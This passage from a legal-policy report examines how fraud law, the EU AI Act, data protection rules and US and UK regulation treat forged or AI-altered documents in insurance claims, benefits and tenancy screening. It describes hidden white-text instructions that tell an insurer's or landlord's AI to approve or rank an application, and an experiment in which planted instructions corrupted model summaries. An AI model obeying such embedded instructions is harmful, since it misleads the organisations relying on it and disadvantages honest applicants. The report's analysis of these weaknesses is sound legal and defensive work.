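US insurers do not always use this power. Debevoise reports that they often pay the undisputed amount when proof of fraud is inconclusive, partly because a customer with a real loss may accuse them of bad faith.

### Criminal fraud

A claimant can keep her insurance money under *Versloot* and still have committed a crime. Under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person commits fraud if she dishonestly makes a false representation and intends to gain by it or cause a loss. The prosecution does not have to show that anyone believed her. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

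The Act treats a representation as false if it is untrue or misleading and the person knows that it is, or might be, so it can cover some slanted accounts. The claimant in the section on wording who couldn't get out of bed last Tuesday may be making a misleading representation if she knows that the reader will take that day as typical. It would be difficult to prove that she intended this and that it was dishonest.

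The Act also expressly covers representations submitted to a system or device, with or without human involvement, so a forged payslip can be the basis of a fraud charge even if only software processes it.

Many US states make it a crime to lie to an insurer. New York also requires insurers to report suspected fraud, so a claimant there may face an investigation even if the insurer would rather just refuse the claim.

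### Benefits and honest mistakes

Great Britain has separate benefit offences in the Social Security Administration Act 1992. Section 112 covers people who make a statement they know to be false in order to get a benefit, or supply a document they know to be false in a material particular. Section 111A covers dishonest false statements and documents and carries up to seven years in prison. To decide whether someone was dishonest, a court establishes what they actually knew or believed, then judges their conduct by the standards of ordinary decent people.

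Neither offence requires an overpayment. On the wording of the Act, a claimant who is genuinely ill but forges a doctor's letter could be guilty even if she qualifies for the benefit. Her entitlement still depends on her illness, because benefits law has no general equivalent of the insurance rule that a claimant who commits fraud also loses the true part of the claim. But a conviction can lead DWP to reduce or stop some benefits for a fixed period.

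Claimants must also report relevant changes, such as a new job or a partner moving in. Under section 111A, a claimant commits an offence if she knows that a change affects her entitlement and dishonestly fails to report it promptly. A claimant who fails to report a change because she misunderstands the rules does not commit this offence. Michigan's MiDAS system treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of a deliberate lie, so it effectively did not check whether the claimant had been dishonest.

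A claimant who acted honestly may still have to repay an overpayment. DWP can recover any Universal Credit overpayment, even one caused entirely by its own mistake, although it can choose not to. For many older benefits, it must show that the claimant misrepresented or failed to disclose a material fact, but it need not prove dishonesty. A claimant who negligently gives wrong information and does not take reasonable steps to correct it can also receive a civil penalty, set at £50 in 2012.

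US Social Security law is more lenient on repayment. The Social Security Administration must not recover an overpayment from someone who was not at fault if recovery would defeat the purpose of the programme or be unfair. Deliberate concealment can be a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison for most claimants.

### Tenancies obtained by a false statement

A private landlord in England who discovers a forged payslip after the tenant has moved in can seek possession under Ground 17 of the Housing Act 1988. The landlord must show that the tenant, or someone acting at the tenant's instigation, knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that induced the landlord to grant the tenancy.

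Even then, the court orders possession only if it considers it reasonable to do so. A tenant who inflated her salary but has paid her rent for two years has a better chance of staying than one who has never paid. Ground 17 has become more important since May 2026, when private landlords in England lost the power to evict without giving a reason.

This rule is narrower than insurance forfeiture because it requires inducement. If a landlord ignored the payslip and relied on a guarantor, the false salary may not have induced the tenancy. The outcome is less clear when screening software accepts the payslip and no person opens it. A court would probably still find inducement if the landlord used the software's result, but that is an inference.

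A US landlord's remedies depend on state law and the lease. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law, allows a party to cancel a contract if they agreed to it because they justifiably relied on a fraudulent or material misrepresentation. A landlord who saw an "edited" warning and signed anyway might struggle to show justified reliance. Many leases also make a false application a breach. Either way, the landlord generally needs a court order to remove a tenant who has moved in.

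### An invented receipt for a real loss

Suppose a burglar steals a camera worth £1,000, and the owner, who has lost the receipt, makes a fake one. Under settled English common law, if she can prove that she owned the camera and that it was worth £1,000, the receipt is a collateral lie and the insurer must pay. If she puts £1,300 on the receipt to get an extra £300, she has exaggerated her claim and loses all of it, including the £1,000.

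If her policy has a stricter fraud clause, the common law may not decide the outcome. A business would probably lose the claim, because a forged receipt is directly related to the claim and meant to strengthen it. For a consumer, the outcome depends on section 15, whose effect is unsettled. Under typical US wording, the receipt would probably count as material and put the whole claim at risk.

The outcome of a complaint about an invoice often depends on whether the insurer acted reasonably. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-4834764*, the dispute concerned the invoice submitted with the claim. The original repair invoice was handwritten and for £7,183. The ombudsman found that the insurer, Ecclesiastical, had reasonably relied on its fraud clause, but did not decide whether anyone had committed fraud in the legal sense.

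Claimants may also submit invented receipts when they increase a claim. Insurance News describes an Australian man who told police he had lost goods worth A$44,655 and later put the figure at A$132,693. His insurer, QBE, found that he had used an online tool to create eight invoices well after their stated dates. He called them duplicate copies. Under the *Versloot* test, the outcome would depend mainly on whether he had really lost the extra goods.

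### An enhanced photo of real damage

The 1982 Australian case *GRE Insurance Ltd v Ormsby* is close to this one. Burglars had forced their way into a property, and the policyholder then damaged the door and lock further before photographing them for the insurer. The South Australian court still allowed the claim because the break-in was real. In 2001 a court in Victoria said that decision was wrong, though it decided its own case mainly on a statute.

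In English law, *Versloot* supports the South Australian result. A claimant who uses AI to make a real crack look more dramatic, but asks only for the true cost of repair, keeps her claim at common law. If she makes the crack look longer to get a larger payment, she forfeits the claim.

If her phone added the false detail without her noticing, she has not been dishonest. That changes if she later notices and still relies on the picture for a larger payment. Lord Hughes gave the comparable example of someone who honestly reports jewellery stolen, then finds it in a drawer but maintains the claim.

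### A chatbot's error that the claimant signed

If a chatbot adds a laptop to a list of stolen goods and the claimant signs without noticing, the insurer should not pay for the laptop. Whether she loses the rest of her claim depends on her state of mind. If she read the list quickly and believed it was right, she was careless, but the law on honest belief protects her. If she knew the chatbot had guessed some items and did not care whether they were right, she was probably reckless. This distinction is well established, but no reported case appears to apply it to a chatbot.

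Kornet believed his theory about the alarm, but he was still dishonest when he claimed to have heard it from the crew. Someone who signs a declaration that she has checked every item, without having opened the list, may be in a similar position.

The same mistake on a benefit form would not normally be a crime, but the claimant might have to repay the money and could face the civil penalty. A tenant whose chatbot overstated her income would have a good defence under Ground 17 if she was merely careless. She could be at greater risk in the US, because the Restatement allows a landlord to cancel the lease over an innocent misrepresentation if it was material.

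### A true claim with hidden instructions

If every fact in an insurance claim is true but the file contains white text telling the insurer's AI to approve it, the reasoning in *Versloot* suggests that the claimant can still recover at common law. The instruction doesn't affect what she is owed, and it may not even be a lie, because it isn't a statement of fact about the loss.

Under a business policy with a clause like Aviva's, an insurer could plausibly argue that hidden text is a "fraudulent means", since the text relates to the claim and is meant to improve its prospects. If the insurer's software never extracts the text, the insurer might find it harder to show that the text could have worked. Lord Mance's concern about people distorting the claims process closely fits the use of hidden text, but his was the minority view.

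Criminal liability is also uncertain. Prosecutors might argue that text written to look like the insurer's own instruction falsely represents who wrote it. They might also use the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which covers unauthorised acts intended to impair how a program operates. Bush and Gray suggest in *Prompt Injection Hacking* that hidden instructions sent outside litigation could lead to civil liability under US fraud or computer-access laws.

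Courts have punished hidden text in legal filings, including Elliott's, but for breaching duties owed to a court. The Brazilian labour court held that the lawyers breached their duty by inserting the command, whether or not it worked. A claimant who hides text in a benefit appeal may risk a similar response from the tribunal, but one who sends it to an insurer owes no such duty at that stage.

The gap is clearest in tenancy applications. Hidden text that overstates the applicant's salary is a false statement and could support eviction under Ground 17 if it induced the landlord to sign. Hidden text that only tells the AI to rank the applicant first probably isn't a statement, so an English landlord who discovered it later might have no ground for possession.

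## What the law asks of insurers, agencies and landlords

Most of the rules on insurers, benefit agencies and landlords were written before hidden instructions in documents such as invoices became a concern. The most important questions are whether the rules require an organisation to test its software against manipulated documents, and whether someone whose genuine document is flagged can find out why and contest it. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring such tests, but it does not cover most insurance claims, and its main duties do not apply to benefit agencies until December 2027 at the earliest. Benefit claimants generally have the strongest rights to be given reasons and to appeal, and rejected tenancy applicants have the weakest.

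### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that qualify, including public authorities' decisions on essential benefits, credit scoring of individuals, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains these entries with examples. The Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The guidelines are not law, but the authorities that enforce the Act will use them as a starting point.

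The Commission interprets the benefits entry broadly. Software that checks sickness benefit applications for irregularities and passes suspicious ones to an official is high-risk, even though the official decides whether there was fraud, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. Software that assesses applications for income support and ranks them when an agency is short of staff is also high-risk. A system like Nevada's, which recommends whether to pay, would clearly qualify. The entry would not cover software that only routes applications to the right office.

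The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. On its page *Essential Services*, the Commission gives two examples, software that translates benefit applications and software that summarises medical reports for an official. The official must still review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

That exemption depends on a check that may not work. A planted instruction can corrupt what a model writes, as it did in Roy and colleagues' experiment, and an official who reads the corrupted summary first may not search a 60-page report for a symptom the summary left out. Yet an exempt summariser does not have to meet the Act's requirement to resist manipulation. An agency can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts, because the European Commission counts parts as a single system if together they influence a decision. The exemption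 also does not apply to systems that profile people.

For insurance, the high-risk category is much narrower. It covers software that decides whether to offer someone life or health insurance and at what price, but not software for home or car insurance. Even for health insurance, the Commission's draft excludes claims management, including software that checks whether a claim is valid or works out how much to pay. The law firm William Fry interprets the draft the same way in *High Risk AI in Financial Services*. Allianz's systems for spoiled food claims and German pet insurance would therefore fall outside the category.

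An insurer could lose this exclusion by using a system for more than claims. If a health insurer's software flags a bill in a claim as a possible forgery and raises the customer's premium as a result, it is assessing risk or setting a price, which the Act covers. The Act has no fraud exception for health insurance pricing, so the insurer could avoid the high-risk rules only for a fraud detector that is a genuinely separate system. This is an inference from the draft, which does not discuss systems that combine fraud detection with pricing.

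A credit score used to decide who gets a flat is high-risk under the Act, even if a credit agency produces it and passes it to the landlord. But the Act excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, and the Commission's examples include tools that look for forged income and bank statements. The exclusion applies as long as fraud detection is the tool's main purpose, even if someone later uses the result to judge whether the applicant can pay.

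An applicant rejected because of a low score would therefore have rights under the Act that an applicant rejected because a payslip was wrongly labelled "edited" would not. If the second applicant were seeking social housing from a public authority, the same check could be high-risk because it would be part of an eligibility decision. The check's classification would then depend on who owns the home, even though the harm to the applicant may be the same.

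### The duty to resist manipulation

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their use. They must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must also include measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" (European Commission, *Article 15*).

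Hidden instructions in a benefit application fit that description well. A court would probably treat the claimant as an unauthorised third party even though the agency invited her to upload documents, because the invitation was to supply evidence, not to instruct its software. No reported judgment appears to have tested this distinction.

It is less clear whether Article 15 covers a forged payslip. If the software correctly copies a false salary of €3,000, the model has not misread the page. But if the system then wrongly finds the claimant eligible, its final output is wrong because of an input designed to deceive it. On a narrow reading, Article 15 covers attacks on the model's workings but not ordinary lies. It almost certainly does not cover a slanted account, because the claimant has exploited no technical weakness.

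Article 15 also protects honest claimants. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unwanted changes in a model's output. A blurred scan is non-adversarial, and the Act's requirement for resilience to errors and inconsistencies should cover it. A system built to reject every unusual file might resist manipulation but also reject poor scans from honest people.

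Under Article 9 of the Act, developers must test high-risk systems before selling them and consider foreseeable misuse. But the Act does not specify which attacks to try or how many may succeed. The controls in Roy and colleagues' experiment stopped most but not all planted requests, and Article 15 does not establish whether that would be good enough.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. Developers that follow an officially published standard are legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

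Developers must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, which go to the agency that buys the software. Article 15 gives claimants no right to see these instructions. A single accuracy figure can also hide a high rate of wrongful flags. If 2% of documents are forged, software that accepts every document is 98% accurate, while software that catches every forgery but wrongly flags 5% of genuine documents is about 95% accurate.

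### Postponement and the right to an explanation

The main duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, partly because the standards were delayed.

Many older systems will have longer to comply, and some may never have to. A company that puts a tenant-scoring system into service before December 2027 has to follow the rules only if it later makes significant changes to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even without such changes. A claimant could therefore deal with an untested benefits system for more than three years after December 2026.

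Article 50 now requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, but the European Parliament and Council gave tools already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The marks should help insurers recognise some generated photos of damage, though they leave the same gaps as the provenance systems described earlier.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the organisation that used a listed high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must answer even if a member of staff made the final decision based on the system's output.

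It is unclear when this right takes effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, and the July regulation did not move it. But the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A refused claimant could argue that the Act already lists the system in Annex III, while the agency could reply that no such system is legally high-risk yet. The agency's argument seems stronger, because a right that depends on a category is hard to enforce before the category takes effect.

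Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, points out that the article therefore matters mainly where data protection law gives no right to an explanation.

### Automated decisions under data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits when insurers, agencies and landlords can let software alone make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. They can do so if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter conditions apply to health data, which many insurance and benefit claims contain.

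A company can't always avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to someone else. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a screening company's "edited" label if landlords nearly always reject applicants who receive it. No ruling appears to have extended the case to document checks.

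The court also strengthened the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court decided that she was entitled to a clear account of how the company had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be acceptable. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a court or regulator weigh that claim against the customer's rights.

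For a flagged payslip, a useful explanation might be that the software found two different fonts in the salary field and would have accepted the file if they had matched. The applicant could then ask her employer why the fonts differ. The explanation would also help a forger, which is the best argument for withholding such details. National laws can restrict access to data to prevent crime, so an honest applicant may receive a vaguer explanation.

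The UK has loosened its version of these rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now generally use software alone to make significant decisions about people, but they must tell the person about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and have a human intervene if she asks. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use health data or other sensitive information.

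An insurer could therefore let software refuse a claim for a damaged fence without one of the old legal grounds, but would still need one if the claim depended on medical records. The new safeguards don't apply if a person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision. That should include an employee who opens the file, considers the claimant's explanation and can overrule the software, but probably not one who approves a list of refusals at the end of each day. The courts will have to decide what counts as meaningful.

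Neither law expressly requires organisations to test their systems against manipulated documents. They must keep personal data accurate and secure, so they would have a legal problem if hidden text made a chatbot reveal another claimant's medical records. If hidden text only gets a false claim paid, the insurer loses money but may not have breached anyone's data protection rights.

### European insurers

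The AI Act does not treat most claims systems as high-risk, so EU insurers have to look elsewhere for guidance on them. In August 2025 EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, issued an opinion on AI systems that the Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk. EIOPA asks national supervisors to check that insurers assess the risk of each use and apply proportionate controls over data quality, records, explanations, human oversight, accuracy and security. It also expects customers to have a way to seek redress.

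The opinion explains how existing insurance law applies to AI. It gives claimants no new rights, so a customer could not sue her insurer simply for ignoring it, but a national supervisor could question the insurer about its controls. An insurer that pays small claims automatically could reasonably apply lighter checks than one that uses a model to assess serious injuries. The opinion sets no maximum rate for wrongful flags.

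The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to insurers since January 2025, sets a more concrete testing duty. All but the smallest firms it covers must test the computer systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year, and these will often include an insurer's claims system. The law does not mention prompt injection, so an insurer could test for server failures and stolen passwords but never test an invoice with instructions planted in it. A supervisor could still reasonably ask why the insurer had ignored such a well-known weakness.

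In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority requires insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. A customer whose receipt is refused can complain to the insurer, which normally has eight weeks to respond. The customer then has six months to take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, as Miss H did after retyping her builder's quotes. The rules do not guarantee customers access to the software's output, but an insurer that can't explain its suspicion will find it hard to persuade the ombudsman.

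Fraud databases have a stricter standard of evidence. Before a member of Cifas, a UK fraud prevention body, records a marker against someone, it must have clear, relevant and rigorous evidence, strong enough that it could confidently report the person to the police. A software score alone should not meet that standard. A customer can ask Cifas to review a marker and complain to the ombudsman if the member won't remove it.

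### US insurers

US states regulate most insurance. In December 2023 the NAIC, the association of state insurance commissioners, adopted a model bulletin on AI, and roughly half the states have since issued versions of it. Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written programme for governing its AI, including any used in claims and fraud detection. The insurer should also test its models for errors and bias, check its suppliers and keep records for examiners.

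Under the bulletin, insurers should also tell affected customers that they use AI and give them suitable information about it. But the bulletin mostly explains how states will apply existing law and does not specifically require tests with forged documents or hidden text. An insurer could satisfy much of it by testing its system on old claims, which would reveal little about how the system handles new kinds of manipulation.

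The NAIC's evaluation tool, which states have been piloting, could show whether insurers do more. Its four parts cover how much AI a company uses, how it governs AI, the details of its riskier systems and the data they process. An examiner could use the answers to ask whether a claims model had ever been given a manipulated file. The tool gives claimants no right to see the information examiners gather.

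Older state laws offer claimants more direct help. Most states have adopted some form of the NAIC's model law on unfair claims practices, which bars insurers from refusing to pay a claim without a reasonable investigation and requires them to promptly give a reasonable and accurate explanation of a denial. "Our system flagged your document" is a poor explanation because it doesn't tell the claimant what she needs to disprove. In many states, however, only the insurance commissioner can enforce this law, so her practical remedy may be a complaint to the commissioner or a lawsuit over the policy.

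Several states now require a person to make certain health insurance decisions. Since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional in California can deny or delay treatment on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. California also requires insurers to review their AI tools periodically for accuracy and reliability. Texas, Maryland and Arizona have passed related limits, which differ in how much they let staff rely on software.

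These laws would often not help someone wrongly accused of forgery. An insurer that rejects a hospital bill as fake is disputing whether the treatment took place, not whether the patient needed it, so the requirement that a doctor make the decision may not apply. The laws are meant to protect patients from automated refusals, so they also don't stop software from approving a claim supported by a false medical report.

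Federal rules fill some of this gap for health insurance. Most people with private cover have at least 180 days to appeal internally against a denial, and can demand specific reasons and free copies of the documents relevant to their claim. Independent outside review is available mainly for medical judgements and cancelled cover, so a dispute over whether a receipt is genuine may end with the insurer or in court.

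### Notice and hearings in US benefits

A government agency that refuses a benefit has constitutional duties that a private insurer does not. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not stop a recipient's welfare payments without first giving the recipient notice of the reasons and holding a hearing where the recipient could challenge the evidence and confront opposing witnesses.

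The court was more flexible in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). It let the government stop disability benefits before a full hearing, as long as the claimant could have one afterwards. Courts now weigh three factors: the person's interest; the risk of error under the existing procedure and how much another safeguard would help; and the government's interest, including cost.

A fraud flag's high error rate should count heavily in this balance. In the earlier example of a check on 1,000 documents, 73% of the flags were wrong. If a call to an employer would resolve most of them, the agency could prevent many errors with little effort. An agency that stopped payments without making the call would have a weak case, especially if the claimant depended on the money for food. The claimant might need an expert to show the error rate, though, because the agency may not know it or may treat it as confidential.

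The constitutional protection is clearest for people who already receive a benefit. The Supreme Court has not settled whether new applicants have the same protection, although many lower courts have found that they do if the law entitles them to the benefit. Federal laws on particular programmes often provide protection where the Constitution may not. States must offer a fair hearing to people whose unemployment claims they deny, and must generally give food aid recipients at least ten days' notice before reducing or ending their benefits.

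Before disqualifying someone from food aid for deliberately breaking the rules, the agency must generally prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence at a hearing, unless the person waives the hearing or a court handles the case. An altered payslip alone would not necessarily be enough, because the agency must also prove intent.

In unemployment insurance, too, the US Department of Labor told states in 2015 that they could not establish an overpayment from a computer match alone. A state must investigate the match and give the claimant a chance to respond. The guidance came as Michigan was switching off its automatic fraud findings, whose central mistake was to treat a mismatch as proof.

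None of these rules specifically requires agencies to test for manipulated documents. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office sets broader requirements for federal agencies such as the SSA. When AI has a major influence on people's benefits, they must test it before use, continue to monitor it, and provide human oversight and a route of appeal. The memo does not bind state systems such as Nevada's.

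### The UK's bank checks

UK benefit claimants can appeal against most decisions. DWP must give its decision in writing, and if the letter contains no reasons, the claimant can request them within a month. Claimants normally have one month to ask DWP to reconsider and another month after its answer to appeal to an independent tribunal. The tribunal looks at the evidence afresh, so it can accept a payslip that DWP rejected.

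A claimant cannot appeal to the tribunal against DWP's decision to suspend her payments while it investigates. She can complain or ask a court for judicial review, which is slower and harder to arrange without a lawyer. For someone living on Universal Credit, the suspension may cause most of the harm, even if DWP later finds her documents were genuine.

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, which became law in December 2025, lets DWP check some facts without relying on claimants' documents. DWP can require banks to search for accounts that receive Universal Credit, Employment and Support Allowance or Pension Credit and show signs that the claimant may not qualify. For Universal Credit, one sign could be savings above the £16,000 limit. DWP planned to introduce the checks in stages from 2026.

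The bank sends DWP limited details of the matching accounts, but not what people spend their money on. A match does not prove that a claimant has done anything wrong. She might be holding money for her mother, or have received compensation that the benefit rules ignore. The government has said that staff, not software, will decide what to do about a match. The Act requires a code of practice and an independent reviewer who reports each year.

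Even accurate bank data can flag many innocent people. Suppose that in a hypothetical group of 100,000 people, 2,000 have undeclared savings that disqualify them, and 1% of the other 98,000 have an innocent reason for exceeding the limit. The banks would report about 2,980 accounts, of which 980, or about a third, would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. An agency should therefore ask the person about a match before suspending their benefits.

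The checks could make forged bank statements less useful, because the bank supplies the balance directly. They would not reveal cash, an account in someone else's name or a false doctor's letter. They also make manipulated input less of a concern, but they do not require DWP to test its language models against it. No UK law specifically requires such a test for the letter scanner or the urgent-message tool.

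The Act also lets DWP recover some debts directly from the bank accounts of people who no longer receive benefits. DWP must first notify the person and let them respond. They can also ask for a review and then appeal. These steps matter because a mistaken deduction could take money the person needs for rent.

### Tenant screening in the US

The main US law on tenant screening is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970. It requires companies that supply consumer reports to follow reasonable procedures to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of their information. In 2023 TransUnion's tenant-screening business agreed to pay $15 million after federal regulators accused it of failing to do this, including by reporting inaccurate eviction records.

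If a landlord rejects an applicant wholly or partly because of such a report, the landlord must tell her and name the company that supplied it. She has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute any errors. The company must normally investigate within 30 days and correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or that it cannot verify. But the landlord does not have to hold the flat during the investigation, or say which item in the report led to the rejection.

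It is unclear whether the FCRA covers companies such as Snappt that look for edited payslips. The law covers businesses that regularly assemble or evaluate information about consumers to supply reports to others. A report can include information about someone's character or creditworthiness that is used to help decide her eligibility. A label suggesting that an applicant altered her payslip seems to bear on both, and the screening company evaluates her file so that a landlord can use the result.

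The company could reply that it assesses files rather than people and only supplies a tool that landlords use. In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument from Fannie Mae, which provided lenders with software for assessing mortgages. A company that receives the payslips, runs the check and returns its own conclusion looks more like a reporting agency than Fannie Mae did. No appeals court appears to have decided whether a company that checks documents this way is a reporting agency.

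If the FCRA applies, a wrongly flagged applicant should learn which company produced the label and be able to dispute it. Otherwise, she may receive only a one-line rejection. The FCRA has a separate notice rule for information from other third parties, but that rule covers credit decisions, not rental applications.

Rejected applicants might also be able to challenge a decision under the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, national origin and disability. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that a policy with unjustified unequal effects can violate the Act even if no one intended to discriminate. A document checker that wrongly flagged payslips from foreign-owned employers more often than others might have such an effect. A single applicant would struggle to prove this because she would need the checker's results for many other applicants.

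SafeRent's tenant scores led to the best-known case of this kind. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, was refused a flat after receiving a low score, although she had a good record of paying rent and a housing voucher that would cover much of it. She and other plaintiffs argued that the score relied on credit history, ignored the value of vouchers and disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A judge approved a settlement of about $2.3 million in November 2024.

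SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing, but it agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless an independent organisation had validated the score. This validation is a meaningful test for unfair rejections, but the case did not involve forged documents, and the settlement does not bind other companies. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects, so applicants may have to rely more on private lawsuits.

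State AI laws add little so far. Since January 2026 Texas has banned the use of AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, which would rarely cover a document mistakenly flagged as forged. From January 2027 California will require larger businesses to tell people when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in housing decisions. Applicants will be able to ask how the software reached its result and, in many cases, opt out or appeal to a person. The rules will not apply to many small landlords.

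Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that covered housing, insurance and government services and would give people the right to reasons and an appeal after an adverse AI decision. Legislators then postponed its start from February to June 2026 and continued to argue over its content, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to an applicant's current rights.

The table gives the main answers to both questions by sector.

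| Decision | Duty to test against manipulated input | What a wrongly flagged person can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU benefits | Yes for high-risk systems, from December 2027, or by August 2030 for many older ones | Appeal under national law; ask for an explanation under the GDPR or, later, Article 86 |
| EU insurance claims | Only general yearly tests of important computer systems | Complain; ask for human review if software decided alone |
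| UK insurance claims | No specific duty | Complain to the insurer, then the ombudsman within six months |
| UK benefits | No specific duty | Get written reasons, reconsideration and a tribunal, but no appeal against a suspension |
| US insurance claims | General testing for errors and bias in many states | Demand an explanation; most private health plans must also allow an appeal |
| US benefits | General testing for federal agencies only | Get notice and a hearing, sometimes only after payments stop |
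| US tenancies | No specific duty | Dispute the report if the FCRA covers the company that made it |
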